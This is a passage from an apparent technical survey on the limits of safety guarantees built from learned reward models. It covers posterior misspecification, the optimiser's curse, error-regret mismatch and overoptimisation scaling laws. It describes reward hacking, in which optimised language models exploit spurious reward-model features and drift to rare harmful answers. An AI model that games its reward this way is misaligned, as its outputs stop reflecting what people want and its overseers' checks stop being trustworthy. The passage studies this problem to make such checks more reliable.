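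Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared a posterior over a network's last layer with one over a linear approximation to the whole network, on regression, classification and language tasks. The last-layer posterior performed as well with much less computation, and it often rivalled ensembles of separate networks. Wilson and colleagues take this to suggest that a network's uncertainty comes from how it uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

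This is good evidence that a last-layer posterior loses little compared with other ways of analysing the same trained network. The evidence doesn't cover properties that the network could ignore and still fit the training data. Using several separately trained networks only partly protects against such omissions, because networks trained on the same recordings can all leave out the same property.

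### Reward models for language

Some reward models for language have the same design as Bayesian REX. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) computes an approximate posterior over about 512 weights on top of a frozen language model and uses it to choose which comparisons to ask people for. A poor uncertainty estimate there wastes questions but doesn't invalidate any guarantee.

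*RewardUQ* (2026) gives the uncertainty of such a model's score as

uncertainty = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where z is the list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer in the frozen network, and H measures how tightly the comparisons and the prior constrain the weights. Two answers with the same z get the same score and the same uncertainty, whatever else differs between them. In the tests that *RewardUQ* reports, this method ranked highest in most settings. But it did better when the frozen network had already been trained to score answers, and with a general-purpose network it fell behind methods that adjust more than the last layer.

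A large language model represents many properties of a text, so the more visible problem is often a feature that people don't care about but that correlated with quality in the training data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) constructed data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" tended to appear with correct answers. When that association changed, a standard reward model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, slightly below the 49% of a model that scored answers at random.

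Such features also affect strong reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five and found that their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing one or a few directions from the network's final representation reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and answer order. Biases towards flattering the user and towards a particular model's style were harder to reduce this way.

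Correcting one feature at a time can also move the bias to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a language model. The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The paper proves that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it, even if the testers know the true reward. Testers can tell the difference if they also examine answers from the newly trained model and track several features at once. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found none reported with enough evidence to tell the difference.

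### Allowing for what is missing

Researchers in robotics have looked for features that people's demonstrations leave unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature a consistency parameter, and a low value means the demonstrations reveal little about that feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies how a robot should then ask people about such features. Both start from a given set of candidate features, so they help when people have taught a listed feature badly, but not when a feature is missing from the list.

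A more general repair is to add an allowance for the missing part. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) suggests this for rewards that are not exactly linear in the features. If some weighted sum of the features is within ε of the true reward in every situation, then with a discount factor γ it gets the return of any policy right to within ε/(1 − γ). The error can affect both the policy under assessment and the best policy, so

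true loss ≤ loss under the weighted sum + 2ε/(1 − γ)

In the highway experiment, γ was 0.9 and the limit for the safe policy was 0.85. An ε of 0.05 would add 1.0 to that limit, more than doubling it. The problem is worse in longer tasks without discounting. Over the 99,994 steps of the do-nothing policy in Beam Rider, an error of 0.001 per step could change the return by about 100, more than policy D's average return under the posterior.

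The allowance also assumes that the posterior describes that weighted sum correctly. In the school example it did not, because the weight on safety also included the customer's dislike of driving past the school. And developers have to choose ε themselves, which means judging how much people might care about something nobody thought to list.

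## Does more human data make the guarantee more trustworthy?

Developers who doubt a bound can watch the person for longer. More data nearly always narrows the posterior, and a narrower posterior usually gives a smaller upper bound on the loss. Whether that smaller bound is true depends on the model of intent.

Suppose the developers of the delivery system consider only two hypotheses, that safety matters a lot to the customer or that it matters a little. Their model predicts the safer route on 90% of trips under the first and 60% under the second, and they start with even odds. A customer who cares a lot and chooses as the model assumes will take the safer route on about 90 of the first 100 trips. That puts the odds at about 7 billion to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, so the starting odds hardly matter. The posterior converges on the truth in this way whenever the model is correct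 and identifiable, meaning that different reward functions predict different data. In standard cases, credible limits also approach the coverage of confidence limits as data accumulate.

More human data may not make the guarantee more trustworthy if no hypothesis in the model describes the person (misspecification) or if several describe the person equally well (non-identifiability).

### When no hypothesis fits

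Now suppose that safety matters a lot to the customer, but that they choose about half as consistently as the developers assume and so take the safer route on only 76% of trips. Under Bayes' rule, each safer trip multiplies the odds on "a little" by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and each faster trip multiplies them by 0.4/0.1, or 4. After 100 trips,

odds on "a little" = (2/3)⁷⁶ × 4²⁴ ≈ 12

The 24 faster trips outweigh the 76 safer ones because someone who cares a lot about safety should rarely choose a faster trip. After 400 trips with the same proportion of faster ones, the odds are about 18,000 to 1 against that person caring a lot.

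With β = 1 in the model, the safer route is worth 2.20 more per trip if safety matters a lot and 0.41 more if it matters a little. If safety matters a lot, a policy that always takes the faster route loses 220 over 100 trips.

| Trips observed | Odds on "a little" | Probability of "a lot" | 95% limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 220 |
| 100 | 12 to 1 | 8% | 220 |
| 400 | 18,000 to 1 | 0.005% | 41 |

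The limit holds until about the 120th trip, when the probability of "a lot" drops below 5%. After that, the limit is too low by a factor of five. Raising the confidence level to 99.99% only delays the failure to about the 375th trip.

These figures assume that the customer takes the safer route on exactly 76% of the observed trips. If customers instead have a 76% chance of taking it on each trip, more than a third of them will take it at least 78 times in the first 100, which is enough to favour the right hypothesis. After 10,000 trips, the odds favour the wrong hypothesis for more than 99.9% of them.

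The developers could notice that 76% is far from both predictions. But if they let the reward difference take any value, the model fits 76% perfectly and they see nothing wrong when they check. The 95% limit then falls from 154 after 100 trips to 119 after 10,000, while the true loss is still 220.

In general, the posterior settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence, also called relative entropy, from how the person really behaves. For a hypothesis that predicts the safer route with probability q, the divergence is

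0.76 ln(0.76/q) + 0.24 ln(0.24/(1 − q))

This is 0.082 for q = 0.9 and 0.057 for q = 0.6, so the log odds grow by the difference, about 0.025, per trip. Berk studied this behaviour in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version that also covers models with infinitely many parameters. They assume independent observations, a prior that puts enough probability around the nearest hypothesis, and a model that is not too complex.

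The nearest hypothesis is sometimes good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show, for example, that a regression model can find the right curve even if its assumption of normally distributed errors is wrong. But which hypothesis is nearest depends on the measure of distance. The customer's 76% is 14 percentage points from 90% and 16 from 60%, so a method that compared the probabilities directly would pick the right hypothesis. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews methods that replace KL divergence with measures of this kind, which are less sensitive to events that a hypothesis makes very unlikely. These methods wouldn't reliably fix the delivery system, though, because comparing the probabilities directly would also give the wrong answer if the customer took the safer route 74% of the time.

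Misspecification can also make the posterior too narrow. Jewson explains that the width of a standard posterior comes from the shape of the assumed likelihood, which may not match how much the estimate varies between data sets. Suppose a customer decides each Monday which route to take for all five trips that week, but the model treats the trips as independent. The estimated rate is still right in the long run, but the model counts five independent choices each week when there is only one. A nominal 95% upper limit on the strength of the preference then covers the true value about 77% of the time, and more weeks of data do not raise that figure.

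### Giving the data less weight

A common repair is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power w between 0 and 1:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)ʷ × P(R)

At w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at w = 0 the data have no effect. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) shows that, with a lot of data, tempering changes the posterior's width as if the sample size were wn instead of n, but does not move its centre. For the customer who decides on Mondays, w = 1/5 is exactly right and restores the 95% coverage.

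Tempering helps much less with the customer who chooses the safer route 76% of the time. With w = 1/5, the odds on the wrong hypothesis after 400 trips are 7 to 1 instead of 18,000 to 1, but they still reach 18,000 to 1 after 2,000 trips. *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* (2023) says more generally that tempering may make the posterior distribution more robust, but not its mean. Jewson adds that a single power cannot, in general, correct the uncertainty of every parameter. In a reward with several features, the right power for the weight on time may be wrong for the weight on safety.

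Tempering can help more when the nearest hypothesis is right but the posterior fails to concentrate on it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed such a case. For each data point they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both to exactly zero. The best curve through these points is a flat line at zero. The model included that line, along with polynomials of degree up to 50, and was wrong only in assuming equal noise everywhere.

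With 100 points, the standard posterior gave a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In the main experiments, which used many separate input variables instead of powers of x, the posterior moved towards more complicated models as data accumulated. It was also overconfident, since its prediction errors were larger than it implied. It eventually recovered, but it needed far more data when the model allowed 100 variables than when it allowed 50. When the noise really was equal everywhere, standard Bayesian inference worked very well.

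Their repair, SafeBayes, sets the power by testing how well the tempered posterior predicts each data point from the earlier ones. In the polynomial example, it set the power to about 0.4, and its predictions were far better. Fitting the power by a standard Bayesian method failed because that method relied on the same faulty likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose the data to cause trouble and that more study is needed to learn whether real data behave this way. But it is easy to imagine unequal noise in human choices, since a commuter may always take the same familiar route but choose erratically in a strange city.

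Choosing the power from the data can also go wrong. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared five methods on a regression that left out a relevant variable, much as a feature list might leave out something people care about. With SafeBayes and one form of cross-validation, the power settled at a roughly constant value as the sample grew. With two versions of Bayesian cross-validation, it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the effective sample size wn stopped growing and more data no longer narrowed the posterior. Some methods can also select an infinite power for some data sets, which collapses the posterior to a single point and would leave a safety bound with no margin for uncertainty.

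### When several hypotheses fit equally well

The customer's trips determine only the product of consistency and preference, βΔ = 1.15. If β is either 1 or 0.5, then Δ is either 1.15 or 2.31, and always taking the faster route loses either 115 or 231 over 100 trips. One team of developers gives β = 0.5 a prior probability of 4%, and another gives it 10%. If both priors treat β as independent of the product, the first team's 95% limit settles at 115 and the second team's at 231, and observing more trips won't bring them closer together.

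Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, summarises the general pattern, which econometricians have studied since the 1990s. If the data depend only on a quantity λ, and the quantity of interest is θ, then

P(λ, θ | D) = P(λ | D) × P(θ | λ)

More data narrows the first factor. The second factor comes entirely from the prior and remains in the posterior however much data we collect. In the route example, λ is βΔ and θ is β. Jiang extends the result to problems that don't split neatly into two such factors, where the posterior tends towards the prior restricted to the values that the data don't rule out.

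Credible and confidence limits therefore do not have to converge. Suppose a company records journey times in whole minutes and drops the seconds. The true average lies between the recorded average and one minute more, and recording more journeys never narrows that range. With a uniform prior, a 95% credible interval eventually covers 57 of the 60 seconds. If the true average falls in the other three, the interval misses it however many journeys the company records. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove that in large samples, credible sets made up of the most probable values exclude parts of such a range, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its ends.

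### Separating values from irrationality

Developers might hope to learn β, or a richer account of human error, together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's entire policy π learns only that p(R) = π. For every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that produces π whatever the reward function is. So without assumptions about the planner, the observer can't rule out any reward function. Whatever policy a system then follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

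Bayesian inference does not avoid this problem. The likelihood of the behaviour under a reward function is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over every planner p. It has no value until someone assigns a probability to each planner, and the behaviour cannot supply those probabilities.

A natural answer is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any correct explanation lets a program compute the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. At least three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

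- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they did, including every slip, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they did and always picks the worst action.

Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation adds much more because it has to specify the size of each bias. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to favour the absurd explanations. It also cannot rule out the mirror image of a realistic explanation, such as β = −1 with the opposite preference in the route example.

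These explanations imply very different bounds. If the customer wants nothing, every policy has zero loss, but if they want exactly what they did, any system that corrects their mistakes does harm.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer, and their results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. They also note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, although the same theorem applies to human observers. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and they hope that a few such assumptions will be enough to infer the rest. A guarantee built this way would still depend on those assumptions, and observing the same person in more environments would not necessarily test them.

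### Ambiguity that does no harm

Different reward functions can recommend the same actions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data would leave undetermined about a reward function, assuming the model of how people choose is correct.

If a person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, unlimited data determine their reward function except for two kinds of change. The first adds terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which cancel over a journey except at its starting point, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average, which leaves expected returns unchanged. For example, if a road is equally likely to be clear or congested, we could add 10 to the reward for a clear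 journey and subtract 10 for a congested one. Neither kind of change affects a policy's loss, V(best, R) − V(π, R), so unlimited data determine the loss of every policy and the bound no longer depends on the prior.

| Source of unlimited data | Determines the best policy? | Determines every policy's loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, known β | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons of journeys, with errors that follow the Boltzmann formula | Yes | Yes |
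| Perfect demonstrations that show every optimal action | Yes | No |
| Comparisons of journeys without errors | Not always | No |

Perfect demonstrations reveal less than imperfect ones because the rate of mistakes helps show how strong a preference is. If two customers are equally careful, one who picks the better route 90% of the time has a stronger preference than one who picks it 60% of the time, but a customer who never errs reveals only which route is better. If we know only that someone prefers short journeys to medium ones and medium ones to long ones, we can't tell whether they would choose a road that is sometimes short and sometimes long over one that is always medium. A bound on loss requires knowing the strength of preferences, and Skalse and colleagues stress that recovering it depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

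The harmless ambiguities can also become harmful in a new environment. If roadworks end and the road is clear 60% of the time, the extra 10 and the missing 10 no longer cancel, and the learned reward for the road is too high by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Any number in place of 10 would have fit the old data equally well, so the error could be any size. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight change in how actions lead to outcomes can make the learned reward rank policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Like their results on wrong models of choice, this is a worst case that a short feature list may exclude. The roadworks example requires a reward that depends on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

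Adding a different kind of data can help even when adding more of the same kind cannot. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other leaves open. Most of the sources they studied have similar gaps within one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Systems that decide when they have seen enough

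A robot can use its own bound on regret to decide how much data to collect. In Trinh and colleagues' method, for example, the robot stops asking for demonstrations once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. If unresolved ambiguity keeps the bound high, the robot keeps asking, which wastes the teacher's time but is safe. If the model is wrong, the bound can fall below the threshold while the true regret is high, and the robot stops asking too early.

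Suppose the delivery system uses this rule with a threshold of 30%, and will plan journeys where the safer route also has a toll worth 1 unit of reward. The safer route is still better by 1.20 if safety matters a lot, but the faster one is better by 0.59 if it matters a little. The system observes the customer on the earlier, toll-free journeys and stops as soon as either hypothesis has a probability of at least 95%. For the customer who takes the safer route 76% of the time, it stops after about 20 trips on average and picks the wrong hypothesis more than half the time. In those cases it always takes the faster route, with a regret of 200% (twice the loss of a random policy), while its calculated limit is zero. If the customer had chosen as the model assumed, at most about 5% of stops would have been wrong.

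Trinh and colleagues' results are more encouraging. In simulated grid worlds and driving tasks, their robot almost always stopped when its actual regret was below the threshold. The share of false stops stayed below 5% until they had replaced about 20% of the demonstrations with suboptimal ones. People in their user study made fewer mistakes than that 20% level. But the method assumes that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features, and they leave to future work how to estimate a particular person's β before teaching begins.

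The robot also chose where to ask for the next demonstration by finding the situation with the highest limit on its loss. This reduced the number of demonstrations needed by about 13%. The choice depends on the same posterior as the stopping rule, so if every sampled reward function makes the same mistake about a situation, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

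## Does the bound still hold for a policy chosen because it scores well?

Developers usually want a bound for a policy they picked because the model of intent gives it a high value. Suppose the delivery company compares 100 routing policies that all have a true value of 0 for the customer. Each modelled value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest modelled value then averages about 2.5, so the company expects a gain of about 2.5 from a policy that is no better than the rest.

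The modelled value minus 1.64 is a valid 95% lower bound for one policy named in advance. For the highest-scoring of 100 policies, the same formula fails in 99.4% of repetitions. It holds only if all 100 errors stay below 1.64, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. With three equally good options, the estimate for the highest-scoring one is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten by 1.54. The excess grows slowly, reaching about 4.9 with a million options.

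The effect doesn't depend on normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the short proof. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(i) − true(i) ≥ estimate(i) − true(j) ≥ estimate(j) − true(j)

The first step holds because no true value exceeds true(j), and the second because no estimate exceeds estimate(i). If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference averages at least zero.

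Real differences between the options reduce the excess. If three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the average excess is 0.54, according to the corrected figures Smith and Winkler published in 2007. Errors common to every option also reduce the excess, because overrating all routes equally doesn't change which one scores highest.

A blog post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the optimiser's decision is not necessarily bad. In the delivery example, the company loses nothing by its choice because all the policies are equally good. But a safety guarantee describes the chosen policy's value, so an inflated estimate makes the guarantee false even when the choice was sensible.

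The Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If the true values of the 100 policies also vary with standard deviation 1, the top-scoring policy's raw estimate averages 3.5 and its true value averages 1.8. Bayes' rule halves each estimate in this case, which is correct on average. If the model of intent is right, a credible bound still holds after any search that uses the same human data, because it holds with 95% posterior probability for each policy separately, however the developers chose it. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. With a flat prior on each policy's value, the Bayesian limit is again the estimate minus 1.64.

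### What fresh data remove

Whether a new test reveals the excess depends on what caused the errors. The company might have simulated each policy on only a few days of traffic, so that the winner was partly lucky with congestion. Or the reward model might overrate something the winning policy does often, such as using toll roads. The table shows the result of rescoring the winner with the same reward model on plenty of new traffic data.

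| Source of the original errors | Winner's first score | Average score on fresh data | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise only | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the variance from each source | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Reward model only | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Holding back part of the data for a safety test therefore corrects for sampling noise but not for errors in the reward model. In the last row, more test data would only narrow the interval around 2.5.

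The same distinction applies to posterior sampling. Brown and Niekum's allowance for sampling error covers a single policy. If a program uses the same few hundred sampled reward functions to search thousands of policies for the one with the lowest limit on its loss, that policy's limit will tend to be too low. Recomputing the limit with a new sample of reward functions from the posterior removes this bias, but it doesn't correct an error in the posterior itself.

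Developers can also train a second reward model on new human comparisons and use it only for testing. This avoids errors specific to the first set of comparisons, but the two models may still share others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then used one to train a language model and the other to score it. A gap opened between the two models' scores as training went on. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the gap understated the problem because both reward models shared the same pretraining data.

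### Low average error and high regret

So far the list of policies has been fixed, but training can also steer a policy into situations that were rare in the data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study what a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution implies about the resulting policy. They call it error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low average error but the policy it scores highest has high regret. Regret here runs from 0 for the best policy under the true reward to 1 for the worst.

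They begin with a positive result. If the data distribution gives some probability to every action in every situation, then a low enough expected error guarantees that regret stays below any chosen limit L. Lukas Fluri's own summary of the paper gives a sufficient level for the error ε, measured as a share of the range of rewards:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest action in the data) × L

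The range of returns is the difference between the returns of the best and worst policies, and it is at most the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ. So even in the most favourable case, ε has to be below 0.71 times L times the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action. If there are a million combinations, the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, so keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00000007 of the reward range. The formula is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof would not relax it much.

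The negative result starts from a fixed error level. Suppose the developers accept an average error of 1%, and a mountain road that the customer hates makes up 0.5% of the training data. A reward model that gives this road the highest possible score but is exactly right everywhere else has an average error of at most 0.5%, so it passes. A policy that uses only the mountain road then gets the top score at every step, so no other policy can beat it. In general, a data distribution permits a mismatch whenever some high-regret policy stays within situations and actions whose total probability is below the accepted error, ε.

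Collecting different data may not help. If 100 bad policies have no situation–action pair in common, any data distribution gives at least one of them 1% or less, so every distribution is unsafe at an error level of 1%. Fluri thinks chatbots come close to this case because a harmful answer can take so many forms. One of his examples is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space, which would hardly ever appear in the training data.

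The damage comes from the change in distribution. The mountain road made up 0.5% of the training data and makes up all of the new policy's journeys, so an error there counts 200 times as much as before:

average error under the new policy ≤ average error in training × largest value of (new probability / old probability)

Importance sampling uses these ratios, and large ones make its bound visibly loose. A reward model can give the mountain road a high score without any such warning.

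These worst-case theorems show that even when a reward model is accurate, the policy that scores best under it can be terrible. They don't show how often training produces such a model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. But the theorems do show that doing well on held-out data from its training distribution doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimise.

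### What a penalty for leaving the original policy changes

Most training of language models subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to analyse reward hacking:

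new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(modelled reward / λ)

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that answer 2 points above all the others, which have equal scores.

| Penalty λ | Probability of the harmful answer after training |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.015% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

A stronger penalty helps here, but it would equally hold back a rare answer that really was 2 points better, because the formula contains only the modelled reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show more generally that the shortfall in true reward depends exponentially on the reward model's error divided by λ, so modestly weakening the penalty can turn a harmless error into a dominant one.

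Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed penalty, some distributions still permit high regret. With full coverage and a small enough error, a penalised policy has lower regret than the original policy, but its regret can still be high if the original was poor. In the standard setting for language models, high regret is possible if, for every prompt, the original model gives some bad answer a sufficiently low probability. A reward model can badly misjudge such an answer's score and still predict people's comparisons almost perfectly, because the answer hardly ever appears in them. Language models give nearly all possible answers a tiny probability, so this condition is easy to meet.

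### Measuring overoptimisation

Experiments show how far optimisation can go before it does harm. The classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human labels would have cost too much. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

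One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a different formula. In that setting a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

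Independent noise like that in the 100-policy example can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if true values and errors are both normally distributed, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the modelled gain, so it keeps rising as the modelled gain rises. They attribute the fall mainly to the shift away from the training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length.

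Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now propose one:

best achievable gain ≈ constant × √(smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula for the peak gold score explained 95% to 99% of the variation, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm of M fitted about as well. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

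The rule also indicates how hard to optimise. K should grow with log M, so in best-of-n sampling the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the search mostly selects errors. Aouad and colleagues derive the rule from a model of picking the best of many independent normal values using noisy comparisons, so it is closely related to the optimiser's curse.

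In both studies, the gold model defines the truth and also supplies the labels. The experiments therefore measure how far a proxy departs from its labels, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out any gap between the labels and what people want. Nobody can plot the gold curve for human intent. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate the turning point in advance, and that general-purpose systems therefore need a limit on optimisation. The scaling rules weaken this argument where the labels are trustworthy, because they predict the turning point in that case, but they don't address errors in the labels themselves.

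### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several of them should leave fewer errors for a search to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 25 reward models per task and size, produced by five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but they disagreed after optimisation, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

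For summaries of Reddit posts, they generated up to 64 candidates and used reward models to pick one. The chosen summary beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of separately pretrained models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same kind of data, so these figures may be somewhat too high, but the ensembles also did better under a differently trained judge.

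Some errors remained because every member made them. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers people preferred. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

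Work from 2026 puts this on a mathematical footing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that the average reward model would produce. Independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of members, and shared bias remains. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error for J judges whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ:

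variance = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Applied to the 100 equally good policies, with σ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Judges | Correlation between their errors | Average excess in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Going from 5 correlated judges to 100 hardly helps. Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the problem either, because it measures only the part of the error that they don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect the shared part from scores alone. Suppose all the judges give long answers an extra point. The scores would be the same whether long answers really are a point better or all the judges overrate them by a point.

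An allowance can still cover error that the judges share if the size of that error is known. Afrin and Shihab show that with K candidates, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log(K/δ)), apart from any constant offset, with probability 1 − δ. Here v limits the spread of the average error. Estimating v requires an outside measure of quality, but noise in that measure can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

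### Making the bound the target

Developers can also build caution into the search. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced a method, BROIL, that takes a reward posterior and looks for a policy that does well even under its less favourable reward functions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended it to continuous problems. Both maximise

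η × (average performance over the posterior) + (1 − η) × (average over the worst 5%)

The second average is the conditional value-at-risk, and the 5% is adjustable. It reflects how bad the worst cases are, which a quantile does not. The user sets η between 0 (full caution) and 1 (no caution). If the sets of situations and actions are finite and the dynamics are known, a linear program finds the best policy. The 2020 paper reports better overall performance than methods based only on the average or only on the worst case.

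On journeys with a toll, the safer route is better by 1.20 if safety matters a lot to the customer, and the faster route is better by 0.59 if safety matters a little. If the posterior gives "a lot" a probability of 10%, the faster route gains 0.41 on average over the safer one but loses 1.20 in the worst 5% of the posterior. BROIL picks the safer route unless η is above about 0.74. Maximizing the average alone would pick the faster route, so below that threshold BROIL does protect the customer in case safety matters a lot.

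The protection depends on the posterior still giving enough weight to the possibility that the customer cares a lot about safety. The customer who does care a lot, but chooses less consistently than the model assumes, had produced odds of 18,000 to 1 in favour of "a little" after 400 trips. Even in the worst 5% of that posterior, the faster route scores better by 0.588 per trip. BROIL therefore picks the faster route even at η = 0, its most cautious setting, and the customer loses 1.20 on every trip.

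A search for the policy with the highest lower bound can still pick a bad one if the sampled reward functions share an error. It avoids policies whose scores vary widely across those functions and favours policies that score highly under all of them. In Brown and colleagues' Atari tests, such a search would have rejected the do-nothing policy in Beam Rider but chosen it in Seaquest.

Researchers are applying the same idea to language models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward score with a distribution, from which it derives an adjusted score for training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) optimises the lowest reward given by any member of an ensemble. In older tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, taking the minimum generally did worse than the other ways of combining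 scores, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement beat the plain average only slightly, for smaller models on one task. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report more reward hacking after more conservative initial training, but they compared only three settings and their measurements are hard to reconcile.

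## What is certified when a language model passes a test scored by a learned harm model?

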